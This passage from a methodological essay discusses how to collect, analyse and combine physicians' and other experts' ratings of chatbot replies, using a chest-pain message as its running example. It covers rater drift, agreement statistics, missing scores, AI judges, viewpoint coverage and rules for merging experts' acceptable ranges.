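Random order also can't remove the effect of contrast with other replies in the block. Suppose the average quality is 25 for the wait-and-watch replies, 70 for the see-a-doctor-soon replies and 45 for the emergency replies. Suppose also that each score shifts away from the average of the replies already seen by 10% of the difference. A see-a-doctor-soon reply always shares its block with two replies that are usually worse, so it gains 2.3 points on average, while a wait-and-watch reply loses 2.2. The gap between these two strata grows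 from 45 to 49.5 points, however many physicians take part.

Each physician's first score is free of this contrast, but with 27 physicians, each stratum has only nine first scores. If physicians' severity has a standard deviation of 10 points and random error has one of 15, the difference between two strata's mean first scores has a standard error of 8.5 points. Researchers would have to pool first scores from many prompts to detect a small contrast effect.

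The extended Rasch model of Mignemi and colleagues includes a separate coefficient for each rater that describes how the previous item affects their severity. A positive coefficient means the rater is stricter after a good item (a contrast effect), and a negative one means the rater is more lenient. The model also lets raters' ability to distinguish good items from bad ones change over a session, for example by improving as they warm up and declining as they tire.

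Over longer periods, a rater's severity may drift. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) reports that earlier studies found some raters stay stable while others change gradually. Uto therefore models a rater's severity in each period, such as a day, as the previous period's severity plus a random step. The typical size of the step differs between raters and measures how much each one drifts.

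Uto compared this model with one that estimates raters' severity in each period independently, using simulated examinees whose abilities had a standard deviation of 1. When two raters marked each examinee, linking the periods reduced the average error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. The error in the examinees' estimated abilities fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. Modelling drift therefore seems more useful for learning about raters than for judging what they rated.

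Physicians in the chest-pain survey rate three replies in a few minutes, so their standards have little time to drift. The risk is greater if they judge replies to dozens of prompts over several weeks. Uto had ten raters mark 134 real essays over four days and gave each rater a separate random order. A survey with many prompts could also randomise the order for each rater, so that no prompt always comes last.

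### Measuring agreement between experts

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the outputs rather than from the raters or random error. Krippendorff's alpha compares the typical gap between two scores for the same output with the typical gap between any two scores in the data. The table gives both measures for two invented sets of three replies.

| Replies | Lenient physician | Strict physician | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
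|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 40, 70, 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Similar | 70, 75, 80 | 50, 55, 60 | 0.11 | −0.43 |

In the similar set, the replies' average scores are 60, 65 and 70, with a variance of 25. The physicians' averages are 75 and 55, with a variance of 200. There is no other error, so the intraclass correlation is 25 / (25 + 200) = 0.11.

For alpha, the two scores for each reply differ by 20, which gives a squared difference of 400. The average squared difference between any two of the six scores is 280. Therefore:

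alpha = 1 − 400/280 = −0.43

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means scores for the same reply are as far apart as scores picked at random, and a negative alpha means they are even further apart.

The two physicians rank the replies identically in both sets and always differ by 20 points. Agreement looks good in the varied set only because those replies differ more in quality. A low agreement figure can therefore mean that the outputs are similar, and a negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean that one expert likes what the other dislikes.

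Alpha suits incomplete designs because it uses every pair of scores for the same output, regardless of which raters gave them. In the chest-pain survey, nine physicians score each reply, which gives 36 pairs per reply and 324 in all. A statistic for each pair of physicians would be useless, because most pairs have one scored reply in common or none. The usual formula for the intraclass correlation requires every rater to score every output, but researchers can calculate a version from the variances in a mixed model.

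Alpha ignores who gave each score, so it has the drawback of counting differences in how harshly physicians score as disagreement. Reporting the typical gap in points between two physicians' scores for the same reply would also help, since that gap doesn't depend on how varied the replies are.

Agreement on flags can look poor when nearly everything is acceptable. Suppose two physicians each judge 100 replies and flag five, but only two of the flags fall on the same replies. They agree on 94 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, adjusts this for chance. Two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so:

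kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

If each physician flagged half the replies and they still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88. Kappa is also unstable when flags are rare. If the physicians' five flags overlapped on one more reply, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.58. Alpha has the same problem and gives nearly identical values here.

The counts are easier to interpret. In this example, each physician flagged 40% of the replies the other flagged and allowed 97% of those the other allowed. Rare flags should be less of a problem in the chest-pain survey, because one of its strata consists of replies that many physicians would probably reject.

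*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used a format close to a flag plus a score. Two clinically trained annotators marked whether each of nine behaviours was present in a chatbot's reply to a distressed person and, if it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4. One reason for the separate mark was that weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is unstable when a behaviour is rare. The separate mark doesn't fully solve this problem, since the kappas calculated above also use only the marks.

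On 60 replies, the annotators' kappa was 0.80 for comforting the user, 0.69 for offering another perspective and 0.40 for endorsing the user's own view of events. Endorsement was the rarest of the three, but the researchers deliberately included more of it in this sample, so rarity probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for endorsement ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so 60 replies were too few to tell whether the annotators agreed well on endorsement or hardly at all.

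### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on expert disagreement. The researchers wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. The messages covered risks such as encouraging suicide, reinforcing delusions and supporting drug use. Four language models each answered 90 of them, giving 360 responses.

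Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote them. This produced 8,640 ratings.

The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's score, Krippendorff's alpha, and the average scores of psychiatrists A, B and C.

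| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
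| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers conventionally call an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor and distrust data with an alpha below 0.67. Every factor falls below both thresholds. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the correlations, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

A larger panel would give more reliable average scores. If one score has an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of k scores has a correlation of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With nine similar psychiatrists, this gives 0.46 for boundaries and 0.79 for active listening. Another nine psychiatrists from the same population would then produce similar averages for most factors. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average might not represent any psychiatrist's judgment, and a larger panel can't fix that problem.

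The figures are also low partly because most responses scored well, particularly on harm, which left little variation for the psychiatrists to agree about, as in the similar set above. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. Disagreement was greatest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, at 0.60 points each, and smallest for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is small.

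The psychiatrists' differences were systematic. Across all factors, A was the most lenient, averaging 4.19, and C was the strictest, averaging 3.64. A gave the higher score in 52% of their comparisons and C in 15%. But a single severity estimate for C would be misleading, because C averaged about 0.9 points less than A on the six quality factors but gave the highest scores of any psychiatrist on the two harm factors.

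C probably found the responses safe but inadequate, which is a coherent view. Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the responses, but their scoring guide defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C had read the scale upside down, an average of 4.73 would mean that C thought most of the responses could lead to death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe.

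Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging the two separately. A simpler explanation for much of the correlation is that, under the scoring guide, a harmless response should get a 5 on both scales, and there were probably many such responses. A better test of whether the psychiatrists judged the two separately would use only the responses that at least one of them considered harmful.

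The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45–60 minutes after the ratings. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and didn't penalise a safe response for missing a chance to do more. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold response could still fail. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot has no access to this information, C wanted it to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

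This last demand explains most of the disagreement about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a 4. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

The wording of the scale probably made the disagreement worse. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek care when needed. A score of 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment. Neither score fits a response that has no disclaimer, recommends care and stays out of diagnosis. A and C seem to have resolved this in opposite ways. Asking separately about the disclaimer and the recommendation might have removed much of the gap between their scores, though A and C would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

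Averaging doesn't help here. A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which the guide defines as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought that described the response. Correcting for severity wouldn't help much either, because a psychiatrist who gives 92% of responses the same score provides almost no information about which are better.

The psychiatrists also said they had to imagine who was receiving each response. B pointed out that different raters might imagine different people. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about the patient rather than the response. This is another reason for the chest-pain survey's instructions to describe the patient, including age, medical history and distance from a hospital.

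### Can discussion settle disagreements?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, that agreement would require someone to give up a defensible view, and that long discussions can produce conformity instead of better judgment. But the psychiatrists discussed only practice examples before the ratings and never discussed their final scores, so the study didn't test whether more discussion would have helped.

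Cooper and colleagues did test it on a different kind of task. Without seeing one another's ratings, four people rated all 52 critiques in the test set and two others rated some of them. The group then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They agreed to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique, not because others disagreed.

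On a scale from 0 to 1, each rater's scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before the discussion, and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterwards. In the vast majority of large disagreements, all the final ratings were within 0.3 of each other. Many of the disagreements arose because raters interpreted a text differently or had different ideas of how much detail a critique needed. Some raters had misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were correct.

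Three large disagreements remained. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about how convincing an appeal to intuition was. The third was about whether an argument had already taken a critique's objection into account. The argument was for forcing neighbourhoods to match the country's ethnic proportions, and the objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters' overall scores in this case ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

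This is encouraging evidence for discussion, but the remaining gap of 0.3 equals 30 points on the chest-pain scale, easily enough to separate physicians who would allow a reply from those who would flag it. The raters were also a small group on the same project, and they spent several hours on 52 short texts. A panel of 27 physicians is unlikely to have that much time.

The researchers had also chosen a task on which they expected people to agree. They asked how good an argument was, not whether its conclusion was true, and they largely agreed about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on its conclusion. The psychiatrists had to decide what a chatbot ought to do, which is closer to judging a conclusion. The chest-pain survey involves both kinds of judgement. Physicians can probably settle by discussion whether reply 3 omits a warning sign, but they may not settle whether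 a week's wait is acceptable.

### Error or legitimate difference?

Researchers can treat disagreement between experts as error or as a sign that more than one standard is defensible. If each reply has one correct answer, then whenever two experts disagree, at least one is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out the consequences of this assumption. Two physicians who disagree about three flags must have made at least three mistakes in total, so at least one of them made two or more. If they agree about everything, that doesn't show that either is right, because they could both be wrong about the same replies.

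If several standards are defensible, the three disagreements may involve no mistakes. The scores and flags look the same either way, so researchers need other observations to tell mistakes from differences in standards.

| Observation | Error around one standard | Several defensible standards |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the same reply again | Their scores change about as much as they differ from other experts' scores | Each expert's scores stay similar, and the gaps between experts remain |
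| Experts explain their ratings | Someone missed a sentence, misread the question or relied on a false belief | They accept the same facts but give them different weight |
| Experts discuss the reply | Their ratings converge once someone points out the mistake | They understand each other's reasons and still disagree |

No single row is decisive. Repeat ratings can rule out carelessness but not a stable mistake. A physician who wrongly believes that heart pain never goes away with rest will allow reply 1 every time. Discussion can expose the false belief, but it can also make a junior physician give in to a senior colleague. To guard against this, researchers could keep the original ratings, have physicians revise them privately after the discussion, and ask what changed their minds.

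People's explanations of how they judge can also be unreliable. Lin and colleagues had the nine experts describe their criteria for scoring business proposals, then used their descriptions to adjust a language model to imitate each expert. Adding the criteria to the expert's professional background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment was tacit, or that their criteria, collected after the scoring, were partly rationalisations. But the study used only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one editing method, so the model may have failed to apply criteria that the experts had described accurately.

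The better test of an expert's explanation is that expert's own ratings. Psychiatrist C's rule implies that the few responses C scored highly on boundaries should contain an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and that those C scored 2 should not. If so, the rule describes how C rated the responses, but this wouldn't settle whether every chatbot should follow it.

The psychiatrists' study has strong evidence of different standards only for boundaries, where the interviews and the scores both show a difference. It has no repeat ratings, so, as the researchers note, it can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. For factors such as correctness, an unknown share of the disagreement could come from momentary errors or factual mistakes. With only three psychiatrists, the study also can't show whether C's view is common in the profession.

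To test why physicians disagree in the chest-pain survey, researchers could ask each one, after the ratings, how likely it is that the patient has a heart problem. If one physician says 1% and another says 20%, they disagree about the patient's risk, and data on similar patients could show who is closer. If both say 5% but only one flags reply 4, which recommends a routine appointment, they probably disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More medical evidence may not resolve that disagreement, and neither physician has to be mistaken.

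## What is lost when scores are cut off and outputs go unrated?

Once a physician has flagged a reply, asking for a score as well may seem pointless. But a survey that skips the question loses mostly low scores. Suppose nine physicians judge one reply. Six give it scores that average 70, and the other three flag it without scoring it. Researchers who ignore the flags would report an average of 70. If the three would have given scores between 0 and 40, the average of all nine lies between 46.7 and 60:

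(6 × 70 + 3 × 0) / 9 = 46.7

(6 × 70 + 3 × 40) / 9 = 60

Statisticians call the three missing scores censored because researchers know only that each is below a cut-off, assumed here to be 40. Ignoring censored scores can put replies in the wrong order. For example, a reply with nine scores averaging 65 and no flags would look worse than this one, although it would be at least 5 points better.

These bounds depend on the assumption that flagged replies deserve 40 or less, but Physician D, in the section on scores and flags, scored a reply 55 and still flagged it. If the three missing scores could be anything from 0 to 100, the average could be as high as 80, and researchers couldn't tell which of the two replies was better.

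### Working around missing scores

The median needs a weaker assumption than the average. Suppose the six scores are 90, 80, 75, 70, 60 and 45. The median of nine scores is the fifth highest, which is 60 if none of the three missing scores is above 60. Ignoring the flags and using only the six scores would give a median of 72.5.

Researchers can also use a censored-data model, such as the Tobit model from economics. It treats a missing score as "somewhere below 40" and finds the average and spread that make all nine observations most probable. If the scores follow a bell curve, the six scores given above and the three flags yield an average of about 55, which implies that the missing scores average about 24. This estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption. If the three physicians noticed a dangerous omission and would all have given 0, the true average is 46.7.

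Missing scores also weaken the correction for severity. A strict physician who flags more replies loses more low scores, so looks more lenient than they are. If every physician who reads reply 1 flags it, the reply has no scores and no longer links those physicians.

Even when physicians score every reply, their scores miss some differences at the ends of the scale. If two replies deserve 90 and 98, a physician who is 15 points lenient gives both 100. This is a ceiling effect, and the same problem at 0 is a floor effect. A censored-data model can treat a score of 100 as "100 or more", but it's better to write labels that reserve 0 and 100 for extreme cases.

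### Gaps from random assignment and gaps from choice

The chest-pain survey has many other gaps. Its 27 physicians could have given 243 scores to the nine replies, but they gave 81. These gaps don't bias the results, because the replies each physician scored were chosen at random.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) explain the standard classification in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the values, as in the chest-pain plan. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on values the researchers have, for example if they seek extra ratings for replies whose first scores were far apart. Otherwise the data are not missing at random, and an analysis that ignores the reason for the gaps will be biased. Skipping the score for flagged replies creates gaps of this last type.

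Marlin and colleagues measured the effect among users of an online radio service. They had users rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the users had previously chosen to give. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a user had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference came mainly from which songs people rated. Part of it may reflect which songs they heard, since users could influence the station to play music they liked.

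About 94% of the users also said they very often rated songs they loved, and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% did for songs they felt neutral about. If physicians behave similarly, a "skip" button would mainly lose their verdicts on middling replies, which are likely to include those near the limit of acceptability. The "unsure" option suggested earlier is safer because it records an answer.

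### What voting theory does with unranked options

Elections raise the same problem when voters rank only their favourite candidates. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2009), in *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting. The Incomplete Case*, consider several ways to read such a ballot. They usually assume that the voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one, and they infer no preference between two unranked candidates. An alternative is to treat the unranked candidates as tied for last place, but this may attribute opinions to the voter that they don't hold.

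How researchers treat a pair of flagged replies can change whether one of them has majority support. Suppose ten physicians read replies 1 and 9. Four flag only reply 1, and six flag both without scoring either. If the researchers draw no conclusion from the double flags, 40% of the physicians prefer reply 9, which is less than a majority, and none prefer reply 1. If the researchers count each double flag as a tie, worth half a vote to each reply, reply 9 wins a majority, 70% to 30%.

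Camps and colleagues also discuss a reading in which nothing can be inferred about a voter's preferences from an unlisted option. This reading fits the six replies that a physician never saw. Researchers should therefore record an unseen reply differently from a flagged one, even though both would leave a blank in the table of scores.

Voters can avoid the ambiguity by ranking every option and separately marking the ones they approve of. *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2011) gives an example with 26 voters and three options.

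| Voters | Ranking, best first | Approved options |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 4 | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| 8 | b, a, c | b |
| 9 | c, a, b | c |

In head-to-head comparisons, a beats b by 14 votes to 12 and beats c by 17 to 9, yet 17 of the 26 voters disapprove of a. If voters had ranked only the options they approved of, b would have beaten a by 12 to 5, because the nine voters who approve only of c would not have recorded their preference for a over b.

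The shortened ballots don't lead to a bad choice here, since Camps and colleagues' method for combining rankings with approvals also selects b. But they don't show that the option most voters reject would win every head-to-head contest. Researchers with complete ballots can see this conflict and decide how to handle it.

In the chest-pain survey, physicians score even the replies they flag, which avoids these gaps. This takes a few extra seconds per flag and lets researchers distinguish a reply that needs one more sentence from a reckless one. Some physicians may give every flagged reply a 0 without much thought, so the instructions should explain that the researchers will use these scores.

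### Too few ratings and too few outputs

Nine complete ratings still say little about what physicians in general would accept. Suppose seven of the nine physicians who rate a reply would allow it. If they are a random sample of a large profession, researchers can calculate a 95% range for the share of the profession that would allow it, using the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

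Here p is the observed share, n is the number of ratings and z is 1.96. The table shows how the interval narrows with more ratings if the observed share stays at 78%.

| Physicians who allow the reply | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 45% to 94% |
| 21 of 27 | 59% to 89% |
| 70 of 90 | 68% to 85% |

With nine ratings, the researchers can't even be confident that most physicians would allow the reply. If all nine allow it, the interval still runs from 70% to 100%.

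Collecting more ratings per reply doesn't help researchers estimate how often a model writes unacceptable replies. The precision of that estimate depends on how many replies the panel reads. Suppose researchers draw 60 replies at random and the panel finds them all acceptable. If the true rate of unacceptable replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. A model that writes an unacceptable reply about once in 20 would therefore still pass about 5% of the time. Statisticians often approximate the highest rate consistent with such a result, at 95% confidence, as 3 divided by the number of replies. By that rule, the researchers would need about 300 acceptable replies in a row to rule out a rate above 1%.

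Giving 300 outputs nine ratings each would take 2,700 ratings, or 100 from each of the 27 physicians. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompts the researchers sampled, so 300 replies to the chest-pain message wouldn't show how the model responds to a patient with a headache.

### Reweighting the strata

The chest-pain survey uses equal numbers of relaxed, moderate and urgent replies to help find both limits of the acceptable range. The model might write these types in very different proportions, so the share of rated replies that the panel rejects isn't the model's error rate.

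Suppose the model writes 1,000 replies to the message. The researchers sort them into the three strata and draw 20 at random from each.

| Stratum | Replies written | Replies rated | Replies rejected | Written replies that each rated one represents | Estimated number of unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and watch | 50 | 20 | 14 | 2.5 | 35 |
| See a doctor soon | 800 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
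| Go to emergency care now | 150 | 20 | 4 | 7.5 | 30 |

The panel rejects 19 of the 60 rated replies, or 32%. Weighting each rated reply in proportion to one divided by its chance of selection gives an estimate of 105 rejections among the 1,000 replies, or 10.5%. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes this technique, inverse probability weighting, as a general method for incomplete data.

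The reweighted estimate is sensitive to single ratings because one rejected reply in the middle stratum represents 40 replies. The estimate would be 6.5% if the panel had rejected none there and 14.5% if it had rejected two. A survey should include many extreme replies if its purpose is to find limits, and more of what the model usually writes if its purpose is to measure an error rate.

Researchers may also write replies themselves to fill gaps in the range. Those replies had no chance of selection from the model's output, so they can't have a weight. They can help show where the limits are, but researchers must leave them out of the error rate.

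### Adding automated ratings

AI judges could rate thousands of outputs that the physicians have no time to read. In *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation*, Uto and Ito (2025) tested using AI judges to fill gaps in tables of scores. They took three complete datasets of human scores, systematically deleted between 10% and 80% of the scores, and tried to recover the original ability estimates. One dataset contained 33 language models' answers to 100 writing tasks.

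Estimates of students' ability became less accurate as more scores went missing. Filling the gaps from patterns in the remaining scores made the estimates less accurate than leaving the gaps empty. Filling them with AI scores improved the estimates, although there was no clear benefit when only 10% of scores were missing. In one example, a student with scores of 4, 5 and 3 had an estimated ability of 0.35. Without the 3, the estimate rose to 1.77. A pattern-based method guessed that the missing score was 5, which raised the estimate to 2.35. The AI grader read the student's answer and predicted 2, which gave an estimate of 0.09.

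Uto and Ito acknowledge that their method treats predicted scores as certain, so it can make the results look more precise than they are. Their AI grader for the writing tasks also had a reference answer and detailed marking criteria, but physicians judging acceptability may not agree on a reference answer or on criteria.

Kim's method uses human ratings to correct the AI judge. In the first stage, the AI judge rates all N outputs. In the second, experts rate a random subset of n. Kim combines them with what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator. If every output has the same chance of selection, it works approximately like this:

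estimated average = average AI prediction for all outputs + average gap between the human scores and the predictions in the subset

For example, if an AI judge gives 2,000 replies an average of 80, but physicians score a random subset 6 points lower than the judge did, the estimate is 74. The method gets its name because the estimate is valid if either the AI predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. The researchers set the selection probabilities themselves, so a poor AI judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

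The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human scores that the AI predicts. Suppose researchers want the precision that n\* human ratings would give without any AI help. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human ratings they need:

n = N / (1 + (N/n\* − 1) / (1 − R²))

The table shows the results when n\* is 200.

| R² | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited AI ratings |
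|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.14 | 185 | 175 | 172 |

With an R² of 0.70, the AI judge saves about two-thirds of the experts' work. But in Cong and colleagues' comparison of human and AI estimates of summary quality, the correlation was only 0.37 (an R² of 0.14), and an AI judge that weak would save very little work.

Researchers can also collect more human ratings where the AI is weakest. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 outputs each and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The plan with the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Another plan with the same precision uses 150 and 45, more than twice as many in total. However, the best allocation saves at most about 13% in Kim's examples compared with sampling both strata at the same rate, and barely 2% when the R² values are 0.6 and 0.3.

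These savings come from formulas rather than a trial with real raters. They also depend on R² from a pilot study, and overestimating it will leave researchers with too few human ratings. Kim assumes one human rating per output, and treats human judgment as the standard and any disagreement between experts as noise. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that such disagreement is noise when experts rate acceptability. The method also estimates an average over many outputs, so it is better suited to estimating a model's error rate than to judging each of the nine chest-pain replies.

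### Answers that nobody wrote

All nine chest-pain replies give advice straight away, without asking the patient's age or whether the pain spread to the arm. Some physicians may think a good reply would begin with those questions, but scores and flags can't show this if the panel never sees such a reply.

Drawing candidates from several models may not solve the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models to the same everyday requests. It placed both on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression. People's preferences were spread widely over both scales, but the models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, in a region that contained only 41% of people's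 preference scores.

Among four responses generated by one model in the ordinary way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time and security-oriented values 30% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help. But when Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Other models also learned these preferences better from training data built this way with one model than from data drawn in the ordinary way from 21 models.

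A survey team could easily adopt this technique by asking a model for nine replies that differ as much as possible, instead of asking it the same question nine times. Diversity in values isn't the same as diversity in medical advice, though, and some replies will differ only because they are bad, which the flags can deal with.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) studied which human answers models miss. They collected human responses to three creative tasks: finding uses for a rope, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter stories. Software converted every response to a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A human response counted as covered if any model response was within a set distance of it.

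On average, the models covered only 40% to 53% as many human responses as an equally large sample of other people's responses. When several models were pooled, each new model added less coverage. The models did worst, relative to people, on unusual responses far from the centre. This is a concern for a survey of what experts accept, because replies near the limit of acceptability may also be unusual. But the study tested only small open models, and an unusual story isn't necessarily close to being unacceptable.

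### Measuring the coverage of viewpoints

Measuring which views a set of answers leaves out requires an independent list of views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built such a list for 60 questions about politics, values and everyday life. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as reasonable in public debate.

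The study recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions, and did three tasks for each one:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read responses from eight language models in random order and rated how well each represented that view, from 1 to 5.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

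The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average. A model's score was the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

Adjusted for differences between questions, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. One model covered two of them, which about 66% of participants held, and the other seven models covered none. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

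Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight model responses represented it raised the coverage score only to 0.69. If a survey team had used those eight responses as its candidates, nearly a third of the viewpoints would have had no response that represented them well.

The threshold of 4 is a choice, like the cut-off for a flag. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried four lower thresholds, but no higher ones, and describe the model rankings as highly robust. The top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, so about 5 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order.

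They also tested whether an AI judge could predict people's ratings, and report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated results. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy because each test replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept the other seven. The rank correlation between the eight predicted scores and the eight human scores is only 0.26. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. An AI judge this inaccurate shouldn't be used to determine which viewpoints a set of candidates covers.

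Coverage also depends on what researchers count. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a Gemini model that wrote book reviews in the voices of different people mentioned 98% of the topics in human reviews. Every model covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that reviewers made. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* counts individual claims from real online discussions and finds that models cover fewer of them once the user has revealed an opinion. A patient who writes "I'm sure it's just a muscle" may therefore get a narrower set of candidate replies.

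A varied set of candidate answers can still omit positions that people hold, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They argue that researchers also need evidence that the positions in a model's answers are valid. In the chest-pain survey, the flags provide some of this evidence, but they can't show whether a reply is missing.

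To find missing replies, researchers could ask a separate group of physicians to answer the patient's message before anyone chooses the candidates. If 20 physicians write replies and six of them begin with questions about symptoms, the candidates should include a reply of that type. A separate group is better than the panel because physicians who have just written their own answer may mark down anything that differs from it. Twenty physicians would probably produce any given type of reply that a fifth of the profession would write, since the chance that none of them writes it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. They would have about a two-thirds chance of missing a type that only one in 50 would write.

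## How should separate judgements be combined into one range?

The simplest way to combine experts' judgements is to allow every output that enough of them accept. In the chest-pain survey, researchers could allow a reply if most of the physicians who rated it did not flag it. But this rule can leave a gap in the middle of the allowed replies, even when no physician's own range has one.

Suppose three new experts, A, B and C, each judge all nine replies.

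| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Expert B | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Expert C | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Number who accept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A majority accepts replies 2, 3, 5 and 6, but not reply 4. The chatbot could tell the patient to keep a note of symptoms or to see a doctor this week, but not to book a routine appointment, even though that is between the two in urgency. B rejects reply 4 as too urgent and C rejects it as not urgent enough, but a simple count adds these opposite objections together.

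### Combining the limits instead

Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, avoids the gap by combining the experts' lower limits and upper limits separately. The paper is mainly about law, where courts judge conduct by what a community considers reasonable. Its endpoint rules use two whole numbers, p and q, and work as follows:

1. List the experts' lower limits from the lowest up and take the p-th.
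2. List their upper limits from the highest down and take the q-th.
3. Allow everything from one to the other.

The three experts' lower limits are 1, 2 and 5, and their upper limits are 7, 6 and 3.

| p | q | Allowed replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 to 7 |

Setting both p and q to 1 gives the most permissive rule, which allows anything that at least one expert accepts. The median rule for n experts sets both to (n + 1)/2, rounded down if necessary, which is 2 for three experts.

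Under any endpoint rule, a reply is allowed if at least p experts accept some reply that is no more urgent than it and at least q experts accept some reply that is no less urgent. The experts don't have to accept the same reply. Reply 4 is allowed under the median rule because A and B each accept a reply that is no more urgent, and A and C each accept one that is no less urgent.

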